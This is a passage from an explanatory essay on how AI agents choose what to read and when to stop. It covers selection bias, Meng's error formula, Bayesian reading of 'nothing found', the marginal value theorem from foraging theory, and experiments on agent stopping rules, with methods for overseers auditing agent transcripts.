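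Following links from one file to the next can also leave important files unread. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) generated codebases of about 30 modules with uninformative names such as mod_a.py. He scored how well various readers could map the dependencies between modules within 20 actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that opened files at random scored 0.538, while one that followed import statements (lines declaring that one file uses another) scored 0.293 after opening the same number of files. A likely reason is that a configuration file connected some of the central modules, so no chain of imports led to them.

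Random choice was not the best method either. A program that opened the configuration files first scored 0.577, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 when it chose its own files. The same model scored 0.737 when it was given the best-connected files, so its own choices had lowered its score. These results come from single runs on three codebases.

An agent's first look at the input can also shape what it reads afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that models often printed a few lines of the input and then designed their searches around what they saw. Suppose the first hospital reports come from a hospital whose form has a field called "Device failure". An agent that searches for that phrase will find that hospital's incidents and miss those from hospitals that write free text. The model's prior knowledge has a similar effect. GPT-5 guessed correctly that the pageant was in the Philippines, but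 guessing from prior knowledge sends an agent to the wrong place first when the answer is surprising.

Whether such a mistake lasts depends on the system's design. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that systems that narrow the candidate files in stages cannot return to a file they have dropped. An agent that explores freely can recover from an early mistake, though it may fail to settle on an answer.

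### Position and chunk boundaries

Tools often cut off their results, and which results remain depends on how they are sorted. The search tool in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents* (2026) returns at most 40 matches, sorted by file path. If a pattern matches 400 lines, the agent sees only the first 40. In a folder where file names begin with the date, those are the oldest, so an agent asked whether pump failures have become more common would see only the early years. If the file names were random codes, the same limit would do little harm, because the first 40 matches would be close to a random sample of all 400.

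Splitting an input into chunks can hide evidence even when the agents read every line. Suppose one page of a report records that the device in bay 4 stopped, and a later page lists an infusion pump in bay 4. If the two pages go to different subagents, neither subagent can tell that a pump stopped. When chunks are *L* tokens long and their boundaries fall at random, two lines *d* tokens apart land in different chunks with probability *d*/*L* (for *d* up to *L*). For lines 2,000 tokens apart and chunks of 8,000 tokens, the probability is one in four. Overlapping the chunks helps with lines that are close together, but not with evidence in separate files.

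Merged coverage figures do not show this problem. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence for some planted defects over several files and pool what all the agents in a run read, so a defect can count as read even if no single agent saw all the evidence.

### Searches that seek confirmation

An agent can also bias its reading by searching for whatever supports its current theory. Suppose three of the first ten pump failures it reads about come from one hospital. The agent searches for that hospital's name, finds six more failures there and concludes that the hospital has the worst record. All nine failures are real, but the agent has not searched for any other hospital by name, so it has no basis for the comparison.

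Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus*, tried to prevent selection bias with instructions. Their agent looked for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages for training language models. They told it not to invent categories of defect in advance. For each hypothesis, it had to look at documents that should be affected and documents that should not, and record any evidence against its finding.

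In a pilot run, the agent suspected that many pages labelled Slovak were really Czech. It then noticed that all three language-identification programs it used misidentified informal Slovak typed without accents, and concluded that about half of the pages it had flagged were not defective. Šuppa and colleagues did not run the agent without these instructions, so it is unclear how much they helped.

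### An agent's search against fixed samples

The same audit compared the agent's choice of reading with simpler methods. In each run, the agent could read at most 300 of the collection's 26.5 million documents. It could also run counting queries over the whole collection, using data such as each page's web address and language score, and these didn't count toward that limit. In the comparison runs, the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, received 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule and had no tools. In every run, the model proposed filters meant to pick out defective pages, such as spam or text in the wrong language. A native speaker then labelled samples of the pages the filters matched, without knowing where the pages came from.

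| Selection method | Documents read | Filters confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Lowest language scores | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Language identifiers disagree | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Most near-duplicates | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent (three runs) | 173 to 197 | 2 to 3 | $2.21 to $2.84 |

The best fixed sample produced more confirmed filters than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost. Even the random sample revealed the largest defect, a network of 1.4 million machine-generated pages. These pages make up 5.3% of the collection, so a random sample of 300 documents contains about 16.

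Each method also missed defects that the other caught. Only the agent's reading led to confirmed filters for a family of adult spam, and only the fixed samples led to them for an advertising widget inserted into unrelated sites and for a small network of 1,717 tag pages. Together the methods covered five kinds of defect.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of how documents were chosen, because the agent also had tools that the other runs lacked and could read much more of each document than the first 400 characters the other runs saw. The labels also measure only the filters' precision, so nobody knows how many defective pages all the filters missed.

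### How much a small bias costs

Meng derives an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average or a share. Suppose that an input has *N* passages and the agent reads *n* of them, so that *f* = *n*/*N* is the share it reads. For each passage, let *G* be the quantity of interest, for example 1 if the passage reports a pump failure and 0 if it does not. Let *R* be 1 if the agent read the passage and 0 if it did not. The formula follows in three steps:

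1. The average of *G* over the passages the agent read is mean(*RG*)/*f*.
2. Subtracting the true average, mean(*G*), leaves (mean(*RG*) − *f* × mean(*G*))/*f*. The top of this fraction is the covariance of *R* and *G*.
3. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), because *R* is always 0 or 1.

Writing σ for the standard deviation of *G*, this gives:

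error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the agent's choice of passages is related to their content. The middle term shrinks as the agent reads more, and σ measures how much the passages differ from one another. The formula holds for any way of choosing passages, but it assumes that the agent correctly judged every passage it read.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 of 100,000 passages and ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would call a very weak correlation. Then *f* is 0.1, the middle term is √(0.9/0.1) = 3, and the error is 0.15σ. If 10% of all the passages report a failure, σ is 0.3 and the error is 4.5 percentage points, so the agent finds failures in 14.5% of what it reads. A standard 95% confidence interval for a sample of 10,000 would run from about 13.8% to 15.2%, which excludes the true 10%. The agent only has to be about one and a half times as likely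 to read a passage that reports a failure as one that does not to produce this error.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would typically be as far off. It is approximately:

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

In this example, the effective sample size is (0.1/0.9) × 400, or about 44, so reading 10,000 passages this way is no more informative than reading 44 at random. With the same correlation, reading one million of ten million passages is still only as informative as reading about 44 at random. Reading half of the input is equivalent to a random sample of about 400, and reading 90% of it to one of about 3,600.

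*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post that discusses Meng's result, warns that people wrongly conclude a sample approaching 99% of a population must be nearly as good as one that reaches it. A 99% sample has almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased, but the middle term of the formula rises from 0.1 at 99% to 0.5 at 80%.

Even correlations far below 0.05 can make an estimate much less accurate. Meng applied the formula to a survey before the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, the answers of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

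An overseer cannot calculate ρ from the passages the agent read, because *R* is 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate it because the true result was known after the election. A random sample of the unread passages can supply the missing information for an agent's reading.

The correlation is also a poor guide when the evidence is rare. Suppose that only 10 of the 100,000 passages matter, and the agent reads 10,000 passages but misses all 10. The formula gives a ρ of only about −0.003, because almost all the passages, read or unread, are irrelevant. The error in the share is also tiny, at one hundredth of a percentage point. Recall is the better measure for rare evidence, because in this example it is zero.

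### Three kinds of conclusion

How much harm selection bias does depends on the conclusion.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| There is an X | one genuine example |
| There is no X | coverage of every place where an X could be, and reliable detection |
| There are this many Xs | a known selection rule, and reliable detection |

One example is enough to support a claim of the form **"there is an X"**, so selection bias does no harm. But someone still has to check the example. In the FineWeb2 audit, the agent reported a network of machine-translated pages that it said contained poor Slovak text. The native speaker judged 7% of the sampled pages defective, about the same as the 8% among random pages. The claim can also go beyond the example. A clause that lets a lender call in a loan early shows that the lender can do so only if no later amendment removed it, which depends on the rest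 of the file.

A program can sometimes establish that an input contains no instance of something without any model reading the whole input. Xu and colleagues built a system in which a language model translates a question into a formal query, and a program runs that query over facts extracted from the code. When they asked for functions with more than 15 parameters in astropy, an astronomy library, it returned two. An empty result would have been good evidence that no such functions existed, because the program checks every function in its database. But the database leaves out files on the project's ignore list, so the result would not cover those. The method also works only for properties that a program can test, and no program can reliably check that a set of contracts contains no unfair terms.

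To estimate the total number of items of some kind from the number an agent found, an overseer has to know each item's chance of being selected. If the agent read a random tenth of the reports and found 12 failures, there are probably about 120 in all. If it found the 12 by keyword search, there are at least 12, but the search gives no upper limit.

In the FineWeb2 audit, a program counted exactly 1,408,437 pages that matched the filter for the machine-generated network. The native speaker judged 74% of the sampled pages defective, which suggests about a million defective pages, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 1.2 million. This estimate covers only pages that matched the filter. For the collection as a whole, the best evidence is a control sample of 25 random pages, of which two (8%) were defective, though the true rate could be as high as 25%. This estimate is rough, but the agent's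 targeted reading could not have produced any estimate for the whole collection.

Many conclusions that do not mention a number belong to this third kind. "The main cause was staff error", "most complaints concern billing" and "this hospital has the worst record" all compare quantities. An agent can find a dozen real examples of staff error without having any evidence that it was the main cause.

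### What "nothing found" is worth

Between proof that there is no X and no evidence at all, there are degrees, and Bayes' rule can put numbers on them. Suppose that an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a case file contains a serious problem. The agent reads part of the file and reports that it found nothing. Let *r* be the chance that the agent reads the passage with the problem, and *d* the chance that it reports the problem once it has read the passage. If there is a problem, the agent misses it with probability 1 − *rd*. The chance that there is a problem after all is then:

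0.3 × (1 − *rd*) / (0.3 × (1 − *rd*) + 0.7)

In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported planted defects at a rate of 0.83 once all the necessary lines had surfaced, and we can use that rate for *d*. If the problem is equally likely to be anywhere in the file, *r* equals the coverage. At 90% coverage, *rd* is 0.747 and the formula gives 0.076/0.776, or about 10%.

| Coverage | Chance of a problem after "nothing found" |
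|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 7% |

If the agent reads only 10% of the material, its report should hardly change the overseer's mind. Even if it reads everything, a 7% chance of a problem remains, because the agent overlooks about one in six of the defects it reads.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The 30% is the overseer's judgement. The 83% comes from planted defects in five review tasks, and a subtler problem could be harder to spot. The formula also assumes that one passage is enough to reveal the problem. If the evidence is split across two files and the agent has an independent 90% chance of reading each, *r* falls to 81% and the result rises from 10% to 12%.

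Selection bias breaks the assumption that *r* equals the coverage. An agent might read 90% of a file and still have only a 20% chance of reading the passage that matters, for example because it skips the machine logs, where problems of this kind usually appear. The chance of a problem is then 26%, rather than the 10% implied by the coverage. A well-aimed search might return only 1% of the file but have a 95% chance of including the right passage, and the chance of a problem would then be 8%. Coverage alone would make the first review look far better than the second.

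The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study show how much a wrong belief about *r* can matter. Recall can be read as the chance that a search finds any given relevant document. With the same 30% and 83%, lawyers who expected to find 75% of the relevant documents would put the chance of an undiscovered problem at 14%. At their actual recall of 20%, the chance was 26%.

Repeated evidence makes "nothing found" more convincing, but only if the agent's chances of finding each piece are independent. Suppose a real problem would show up in ten separate reports. At 10% coverage, the chance of missing all ten is 0.917^10, or 42%, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a problem to 15%. But if all ten writers used the same euphemism, a single keyword search could miss every report. The ten reports would then count as little more than one, and the chance of a problem would be back near 28%. People who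 knew how the agent searches could choose their words to avoid detection.

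## When to leave a document: the rule from foraging theory

An agent's chance of reading the passage that matters depends on which files it opens and how far it reads into each one before moving on. Ecologists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, that of when an animal should stop feeding in one place and go to another. Their answer explains why an agent that reads efficiently may leave most of every document unread, and it gives an auditor a leaving point to compare with the transcript.

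### The marginal value theorem

In foraging theory, a patch is a place with a limited stock of food, such as a bush with berries. A bird finds the easy berries first, so each further minute on the bush yields fewer berries. The travel time is how long the bird takes to fly to the next bush, and it eats nothing on the way. The bird's residence time is how long it stays on a bush, and its giving-up time is how long it goes without a berry before it leaves.

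The ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem in 1976. According to the theorem, a forager gets the most food per hour if it leaves each patch when the rate at which it finds food there drops to its average rate for the whole area, including travel time.

The derivation is short if all patches are alike. Let *g*(*t*) be the food a forager finds in *t* minutes on a patch, and let τ be the travel time between patches. Each visit takes *t* + τ minutes in all, so the long-run rate is:

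*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ)

1. At the best *t*, the derivative of *R* is zero. By the quotient rule, this means *g*′(*t*) × (*t* + τ) − *g*(*t*) = 0.
2. Rearranging gives *g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ).
3. The left side is the rate at which the forager is finding food at that moment, and the right side is its average rate.

Before this point, another minute on the patch yields more than an average minute and so raises the average, but staying past it lowers the average.

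*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general version, in which patches differ. The forager should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there falls to a certain level, which is the same for every kind of patch. It therefore stays longer on rich patches, where the rate takes longer to fall that far. If even the first minute on a patch yields less than the average, it should skip that patch.

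Animals roughly follow the rule. In a 1977 experiment by R. A. Cowie, great tits stayed longer on each patch when the patches were farther apart, as the theorem predicts. In a later experiment, guinea pigs and armadillos also changed their behaviour in the predicted direction, but they stayed on each patch longer than was optimal.

### From berries to documents

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, extended these models to people looking for information. A person reading a website has to decide when to move on to another, just as a bird has to decide when to leave a bush. They use the term "information scent" for the cues, such as a title or the text of a link, that people use to judge what a source contains before they read it. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, explain that a strong scent makes people more likely to put effort into a source, while a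 weak one may lead them to abandon it.

The same quantities have counterparts in an agent's run:

| Foraging theory | An agent reading files |
|---|---|
| Patch | a file, document or source |
| Food | useful facts |
| Time | tokens |
| Travel cost | tokens spent choosing and opening another file |
| Residence time | tokens read in one file before leaving it |
| Giving-up time | tokens read since the last useful fact |
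| Scent | file names, headings, search snippets |

In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) had already used the theorem to make a practical prediction about Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a document collection into clusters. Users scrolled through the titles in a cluster and picked out the relevant ones. Because the titles were in no particular order, users found relevant ones at a steady rate. If the program listed the most promising titles first, users would find more per minute overall and should spend less time in each cluster. An efficient reader with better tools therefore reads less of each source.

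### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a large supply of 100-page reports, each containing about ten useful facts, most of them near the front. Each page reveals about a twentieth of the facts that the agent has not yet found in that report. After *t* pages, it has found:

*g*(*t*) = 10 × (1 − e^(−*t*/20))

Putting this into the theorem's condition and simplifying gives:

(*t* + τ)/20 = e^(*t*/20) − 1

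The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but a computer solves it instantly. If switching to another report takes as much effort as reading 10 pages, the best forager leaves after about 17 pages. By then it has found 5.8 of the ten facts, and the current page is yielding 0.21 facts. Its average over the 27 pages of effort, including the switch, is also 0.21 facts per page, as the theorem requires.

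| Cost of switching | Pages read per report | Share of facts found | Facts per page of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pages | 42 | 88% | 0.06 |
| 10 pages | 17 | 58% | 0.21 |
| 1 page | 6 | 26% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 pages | 2 | 9% | 0.45 |

The less time it takes to switch reports, the less of each one the best forager reads. If switching takes as long as reading one page, it leaves each report after 6 pages, with 26% of the facts. It collects facts almost twice as fast as it would if switching took as long as reading 10 pages. A run can therefore be efficient but miss most of the facts in the reports it opens, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

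When the switching overhead τ is small, the solution is close to *t* = √(40τ), so a hundredfold fall in τ reduces the reading by a factor of about ten. Agents are probably at this end of the table. A command that opens a new file is often no longer than one that prints the next part of the current file, so switching may add almost no overhead. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) also treats switching as adding nothing extra. In its framework, a search agent either takes the next document from an existing list of results or starts a new list, and both moves count as reading one document.

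### Does the agent know the average rate?

The theorem compares the current patch with the average for the whole area, so the forager has to know that average. An agent that has just opened its first file does not know what the other 2,999 contain. If it expects them to be richer than they are, it will leave the first file too early.

Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, compared two simple leaving rules that do not need this knowledge. One is to leave after finding a fixed number of items, and the other is to leave after a fixed time without a find. They scored each rule by the food it collected, as a percentage of what a forager would collect if it recognised each kind of patch on arrival. When all patches were alike, the counting rule achieved 99.9%. As the difference between rich and poor patches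 grew, it fell to 27%, while the timing rule stayed near 89%. The timing rule did better once rich patches were more than about a quarter above the mean and poor patches were more than about a quarter below it.

Files in a real input usually differ by much more than that, so an agent that does not know what a file holds would do better to leave once it has gone too long without finding anything useful. But an agent following this rule can miss an important admission on page 70 of a routine maintenance log, because it would leave during the long dull stretch before that page.

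### Do returns diminish?

The theorem also assumes that the rate of finding facts falls as the reader continues. Pirolli and Card suspected that this holds for most tasks, for example because relevant documents partly repeat one another. News stories also fit this assumption well because they put the main facts at the top.

Not every document yields less as the agent reads on. If useful facts are spread evenly through a report, as the relevant titles were in Scatter/Gather, each page is worth as much as the last. Staying then always raises the average rate of gain, because the time spent switching is spread over more pages, so a forager that finds a report worth reading should read all of it. In other reports, the most useful pages come late. An accident investigation may open with the site and the weather and give the cause only near the end, so an agent that judges it by the first few pages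 will leave before reaching the cause.

Kilpatrick and El Hady also simulated a forager with a false belief about how fast patches run out. When it overestimated the speed, it left patches early and collected less food. An agent used to documents that put the main points first could make the same error with documents that build up to them.

### Are the documents independent?

The theorem assumes that what a forager eats on one patch does not change the value of another. This is often false for text. *Scent of Knowledge* (Qian and Liu, 2025) gives the example of someone attending the NeurIPS conference who asks whether they need a visa. The answer depends on the conference's location and the person's own details, and the two are in different sources. The personal details look useless to a reader who does not yet know the country. An agent that opened them first and moved on would have to realise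 later that it should go back.

Reading one document can also lower the value of another. A second report of the same incident adds little to the first, even if it would be informative on its own.

A file's location can also help an agent decide what to read next. Files in the same folder often cover the same subject, so a find in one is a reason to check its neighbours before going elsewhere. Charnov's theorem does not explicitly model where resources lie, which Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil list as a limitation in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*.

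### Are all facts worth the same?

Pirolli and Card measured value by counting the relevant documents users collected. A count is reasonable for someone gathering background material, but it is a poor measure in a safety review, where one fact can outweigh all the others.

Suppose a case file holds 100 of the reports from the worked example, and one sentence in its 10,000 pages records that a technician disabled an alarm. Switching reports takes as long as reading one page, so the best forager reads 6 pages of each report and collects about 260 of the 1,000 ordinary facts. If the sentence is equally likely to be on any page, the forager has only a 6% chance of seeing it. Finding it would raise the forager's score only from about 260 facts to 261.

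Giving the sentence more weight helps less than one might expect. Suppose it is worth 10,000 ordinary facts. Every page then has an extra expected value of one fact, twice what the first page of a report yields in ordinary facts. The best forager still leaves each report after about 12 pages, because the next report offers the same chance per page of finding the sentence, plus a fresh supply of ordinary facts. It would read every report to the end only if the sentence were worth about 100,000 facts. The page of reading lost in switching would then be worth as much as all ten ordinary facts in the next report.

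A better rule for this case compares the expected value of further reading with its cost. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst's time costs £5 per document and a relevant document saves £200 in litigation. In the simplest case, where each document is judged separately, the next one is worth reading if it has at least a 2.5% chance of being relevant. If missing a relevant document could cost £1 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 200,000, which may mean reading everything in a safety review.

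### What happens when the input runs out

The theorem assumes an endless supply of fresh patches, which is why its rule can have an agent leave a report with three quarters of the facts unread. An agent with a case file of 100 reports will have visited them all after about 700 pages of effort. It may still have plenty of its budget left, and the theorem does not cover whether it should then stop or go back to the reports it left.

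If the overseer allows 2,000 pages of effort, the agent can spend 20 on each report, including one on switching. It then finds 61% of the facts instead of 26%, but its rate drops from 0.37 to 0.31 facts per page, which is worse by the theorem's standard. Finding 95% of the facts would take about 6,100 pages.

Huo and colleagues score a search by how many relevant documents it finds within a fixed budget, which suits this situation. An agent scored this way gains nothing by finishing early. One method they describe, move-to-front, keeps reading a list of results as long as it yields relevant documents. After an irrelevant one, it switches to another list and returns to the earlier lists later. An auditor should therefore find out whether the user wanted facts quickly or wanted as many as possible, because the same transcript can be good for one purpose and poor for the other.

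### Foragers that want information

An agent that collects useful facts is like an animal collecting food. But an overseer may also want to know how much a file contains, for example whether it has defects beyond the three the agent reported. Kilpatrick and El Hady compare foragers with these two aims. Their reward seeker maximises its food per unit of time, while their information seeker tries to learn about the patches themselves.

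When all patches are equally rich but the forager doesn't know how rich, the information seeker should stay at least as long as the reward seeker, however much time or energy travel takes. Kilpatrick and El Hady prove this for patches that hold one or two items, and their calculations give the same result for richer patches. Finds become less frequent as a patch empties, and this slowdown indicates how much the patch held at the start. The last part of a visit therefore still provides information, though it yields little food.

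On patches of ten items, the reward seeker typically left after 3.5 units of time when travel took 0.5 units, and after 8.2 when travel took 4. The information seeker left after about 31 in both cases, having eaten nearly everything. The gap is widest when travel time is short, as it seems to be for agents.

The result reverses if some patches are rich, others are poor, and the forager wants to know what share are rich. However long it stays on a patch, it learns the type of only that one, so the information seeker should leave rich patches earlier than the reward seeker to visit more patches.

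When an agent should leave a document depends on the question its overseer wants answered. An agent has to read well past the point where one collecting facts would leave before it can report that a contract contains no other unusual clauses. To estimate what share of contracts are unusual, it should open many and read each only until it can classify it. An agent that moves on whenever its finds slow down may be excellent at collecting facts, but it has weak grounds for reporting that a contract contains nothing else unusual.

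### Comparing the transcript with the predicted leaving point

An auditor does not need access to an agent's reasoning to make this comparison. Kilpatrick and El Hady point out that residence time and the amount eaten are both visible from outside. In a transcript, they correspond to the text surfaced from each file and the useful facts in it. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. List the passages surfaced from each file in the order the agent saw them, and mark the useful facts. A second reader should do the marking, because the agent may have overlooked some.
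2. Divide all the facts found by all the tokens spent, including those spent on switching. This is the average rate for the run.
3. For each file, calculate the rate over the last stretch before the agent left.
4. Flag the files where this rate was well above the average.

Suppose the average is 0.37 facts per page, and the agent left one file after five pages that contained five facts. By the theorem it should have stayed, so the rest of that file is a good place to look for missed evidence. However, the agent may not have chosen to leave, because the harness may have cut the output short.

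A single file is weak evidence that an agent left too early, because facts turn up at irregular intervals. At an average of 0.37 facts per page, about 16% of five-page stretches would contain none by chance. The comparison works better across many files of the same kind, where a consistent pattern of leaving early would be easier to see.

The theory also suggests that an efficient agent leaves value unread in the later pages of files it opened and in files that looked too poor to read. The diet model in Pirolli and Card's 1995 paper covers the second case. In this model, a forager takes either every item of a given kind or none. For example, if junk mail is not worth reading, a person should ignore it however much of it arrives. By the same logic, an agent that judges machine logs less useful than the average file will skip all of them. An auditor who finds one type of file entirely unread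 should suspect such a choice and sample that type separately. The agent's judgement may rest only on scent, which can mislead by accident or because an author intended it to.

Following the theorem doesn't guarantee completeness. The agent in the worked example follows it perfectly and still misses 74% of the facts. The auditor also has to guess how the curve continues beyond the last page the agent read, because the transcript contains no facts from there. The auditor can test that guess only by reading some of the unread pages.

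### How well the theorem describes language-model agents

No published study appears to have fitted the marginal value theorem to language-model agents reading documents. An auditor can therefore use the predicted leaving point as a standard for efficient reading, but not as a forecast of when an agent will leave a document.

The evidence for people is better. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) compares a model's predictions with the recorded actions of people using Scatter/Gather. Azzopardi and Roegiest cite later studies in which foraging theory helped explain web browsing and professional search.

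Developers have mostly used the theory to design agents. Qian and Liu trained a model with rewards for correct answers and for finding relevant evidence, and reduced the total reward for each step after the second. *SCOUT* (2026) describes an agent for long texts that can search, skim or read closely, and can check what information it still lacks. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) presents a web agent that uses preset weights for different kinds of scent. The theory can inspire useful tools, but the rewards and weights that designers choose don't show when other agents leave a file.

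Fonseca and colleagues came closer to testing the theorem by training agents to collect rewards from two patches in a simple video game. Agents that learned to predict how the game would respond left patches at close to the times the theorem predicts, though they tended to stay too long. The agents were not language models, and unlike a document, the game gave them a reward at every step.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked small open language models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named several animals of one kind, such as sea animals, before switching to another. In four of the models, the researchers could use a method that estimates from internal activity which words a model is inclined to produce. They counted the strongly active animal names from the current category that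 the model had not yet used. As these ran out, a switch became more likely. This resembles leaving a depleted patch, but the models were recalling words from memory, with no files to open and no clear equivalent to the effort of travelling between patches.

Work on when agents should stop has mostly used other standards. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) derives a rule that, like Charnov's, weighs marginal value against cost, but applies it to how many tools an agent should acquire. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) has models read a text chunk by chunk and compares where they stop with where the evidence is, which is possible only when someone already knows the answer.

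There is also some evidence against assuming agents forage well. The theorem requires a forager to become more willing to leave as it finds less, but in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), no unaided agent became more likely to stop searching as useless results accumulated.

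## What makes agents stop in practice

The marginal value theorem gives the point at which an efficient reader would leave a document, but real agents also stop for other reasons. An agent's reason for stopping affects what an overseer can infer about the text it left unread.

### Four triggers

Suppose the agent with the hospital incident reports stops after 20 searches and names eleven hospitals. It may have stopped because its last few searches turned up no new ones, because it had done about as many searches as it usually does, because it ran out of budget, or because it decided that eleven was enough.

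| Trigger | The agent stops when | What would move the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | what it has read settles the question, or shows that a source is no use | different text in the input |
| Elapsed steps | it has worked for about as long as it usually does | neither the text nor the budget |
| Deadline | its budget is nearly used up | a larger budget |
| First acceptable answer | it has something it can submit | a plausible answer that turns up earlier or later |

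Unlike the other triggers, an evidence-based trigger gives the overseer some reason to think that further reading would have added little.

Success rates are a poor way to tell why an agent stopped, because it can stop for a bad reason and still be right. *The Model Knows When to Stop* includes a baseline that stops reading at a random chunk. In one test, this baseline scored 0.481, against 0.517 for reading every chunk, and used half the tokens. In another, random stopping lowered the score from 1.000 to 0.675. A good score may therefore only mean that the stopping point mattered little for that task.

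### An experiment with a broken search tool

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, from October 2026, describes an experiment that separates the triggers for stopping. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, including those two. It could take up to eight actions and had to use one of them to answer.

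The researchers could make the search tool fail, so that it returned paragraphs from another question's collection. They used six schedules: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results, or failed from the third result onwards. An agent does poorly on some of these schedules if it gives up at the first bad result, and on others if it never gives up.

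At each step, the harness copied the conversation and added a question to the copy about whether the latest result was useful. It kept the question and the model's reply out of the original conversation, so they did not affect the run.

The main measure compares stopping at the same step after different histories. Suppose an agent has received five results. In one run it judged all five useless, and in another it judged the second useful and the last three useless. It has used the same number of actions in both, so an agent that stops by the clock or at a deadline is equally likely to answer in either. An agent that stops because the source keeps failing is more likely to answer in the first. With the number of results held fixed, the contrast is:

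Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Here "useless" and "useful" are the agent's own judgments. The researchers pooled the contrast over decisions made after three to six results. A positive value means stopping follows accumulated failures, and zero is consistent with stopping by a clock or a deadline. A negative value means the agent answers more readily once it has seen something useful.

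A simpler measure, which compares how often agents answer after four or five failures with how often they answer after one or two, can be misleading. A simulated agent that ignored its results and always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.50 on that measure, but its Δ was zero.

### Agents recognised useless results but kept searching

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. When they first retrieved one of the two paragraphs they needed, all but one of the main models called it useful 77–98% of the time, so most of the models were not calling everything useless.

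The agents rarely stopped after judging their results useless. After five such results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of the 284 questions where it had judged five results in a row useless. When the harness made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them.

Those correct answers came largely from the model's memory, as the tool had returned nothing useful. An agent reviewing a case file usually can't answer from memory, so the version of the experiment with a second, working search tool is a better parallel. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, compared with only 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. An agent as slow to switch as Llama could spend most of its budget on one bad search and leave the rest of a folder unread.

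The researchers then tried telling the agents more. The table gives Δ for each version.

| Model | Unaided | Budget stated | Stopping rule in prompt | Running count shown | Rule enforced by harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | not run | +0.33 |

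The stopping rule told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. When the rule was in the prompt, only two of the four agents followed it, and only partly. Showing the agents a running count of the results they had judged useless did not make them stop when it reached five. Permission to answer from memory barely changed how two of the smaller models behaved, but Qwen3-8B began answering too soon. On questions where the tool recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

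Stating the budget made the three smallest models answer, but mostly on their last action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls to the broken tool but were no more successful.

### A stopping rule that the harness enforces

In the last version, the harness applied the rule itself by removing every action except answering after five useless judgments in a row. The positive values of Δ follow directly from this design, so the change in success is more informative. Averaged over the six schedules, success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

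Success scores were similar under the enforced rule and a stated budget. Qwen3-8B scored 0.474 with the rule and 0.464 with the budget, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.572 and 0.581. Only changing the deadline clearly separated the two, because doubling the budget did not move the enforced stopping point for most models.

The threshold of five suits a tool that recovers within three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule stopped the agent just too soon, and success on those questions fell by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Real folders can contain much longer runs of irrelevant files. If the hospital reports are sorted by hospital, an agent might need to open fifty irrelevant ones before reaching the first pump failure, and a rule like this would stop it at the fifth.

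Stopping a run from outside can also waste work if the signal is weak. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a coding agent's early steps whether it would fail, and restarted the runs that looked likely to fail. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

### Do stronger models stop on the evidence?

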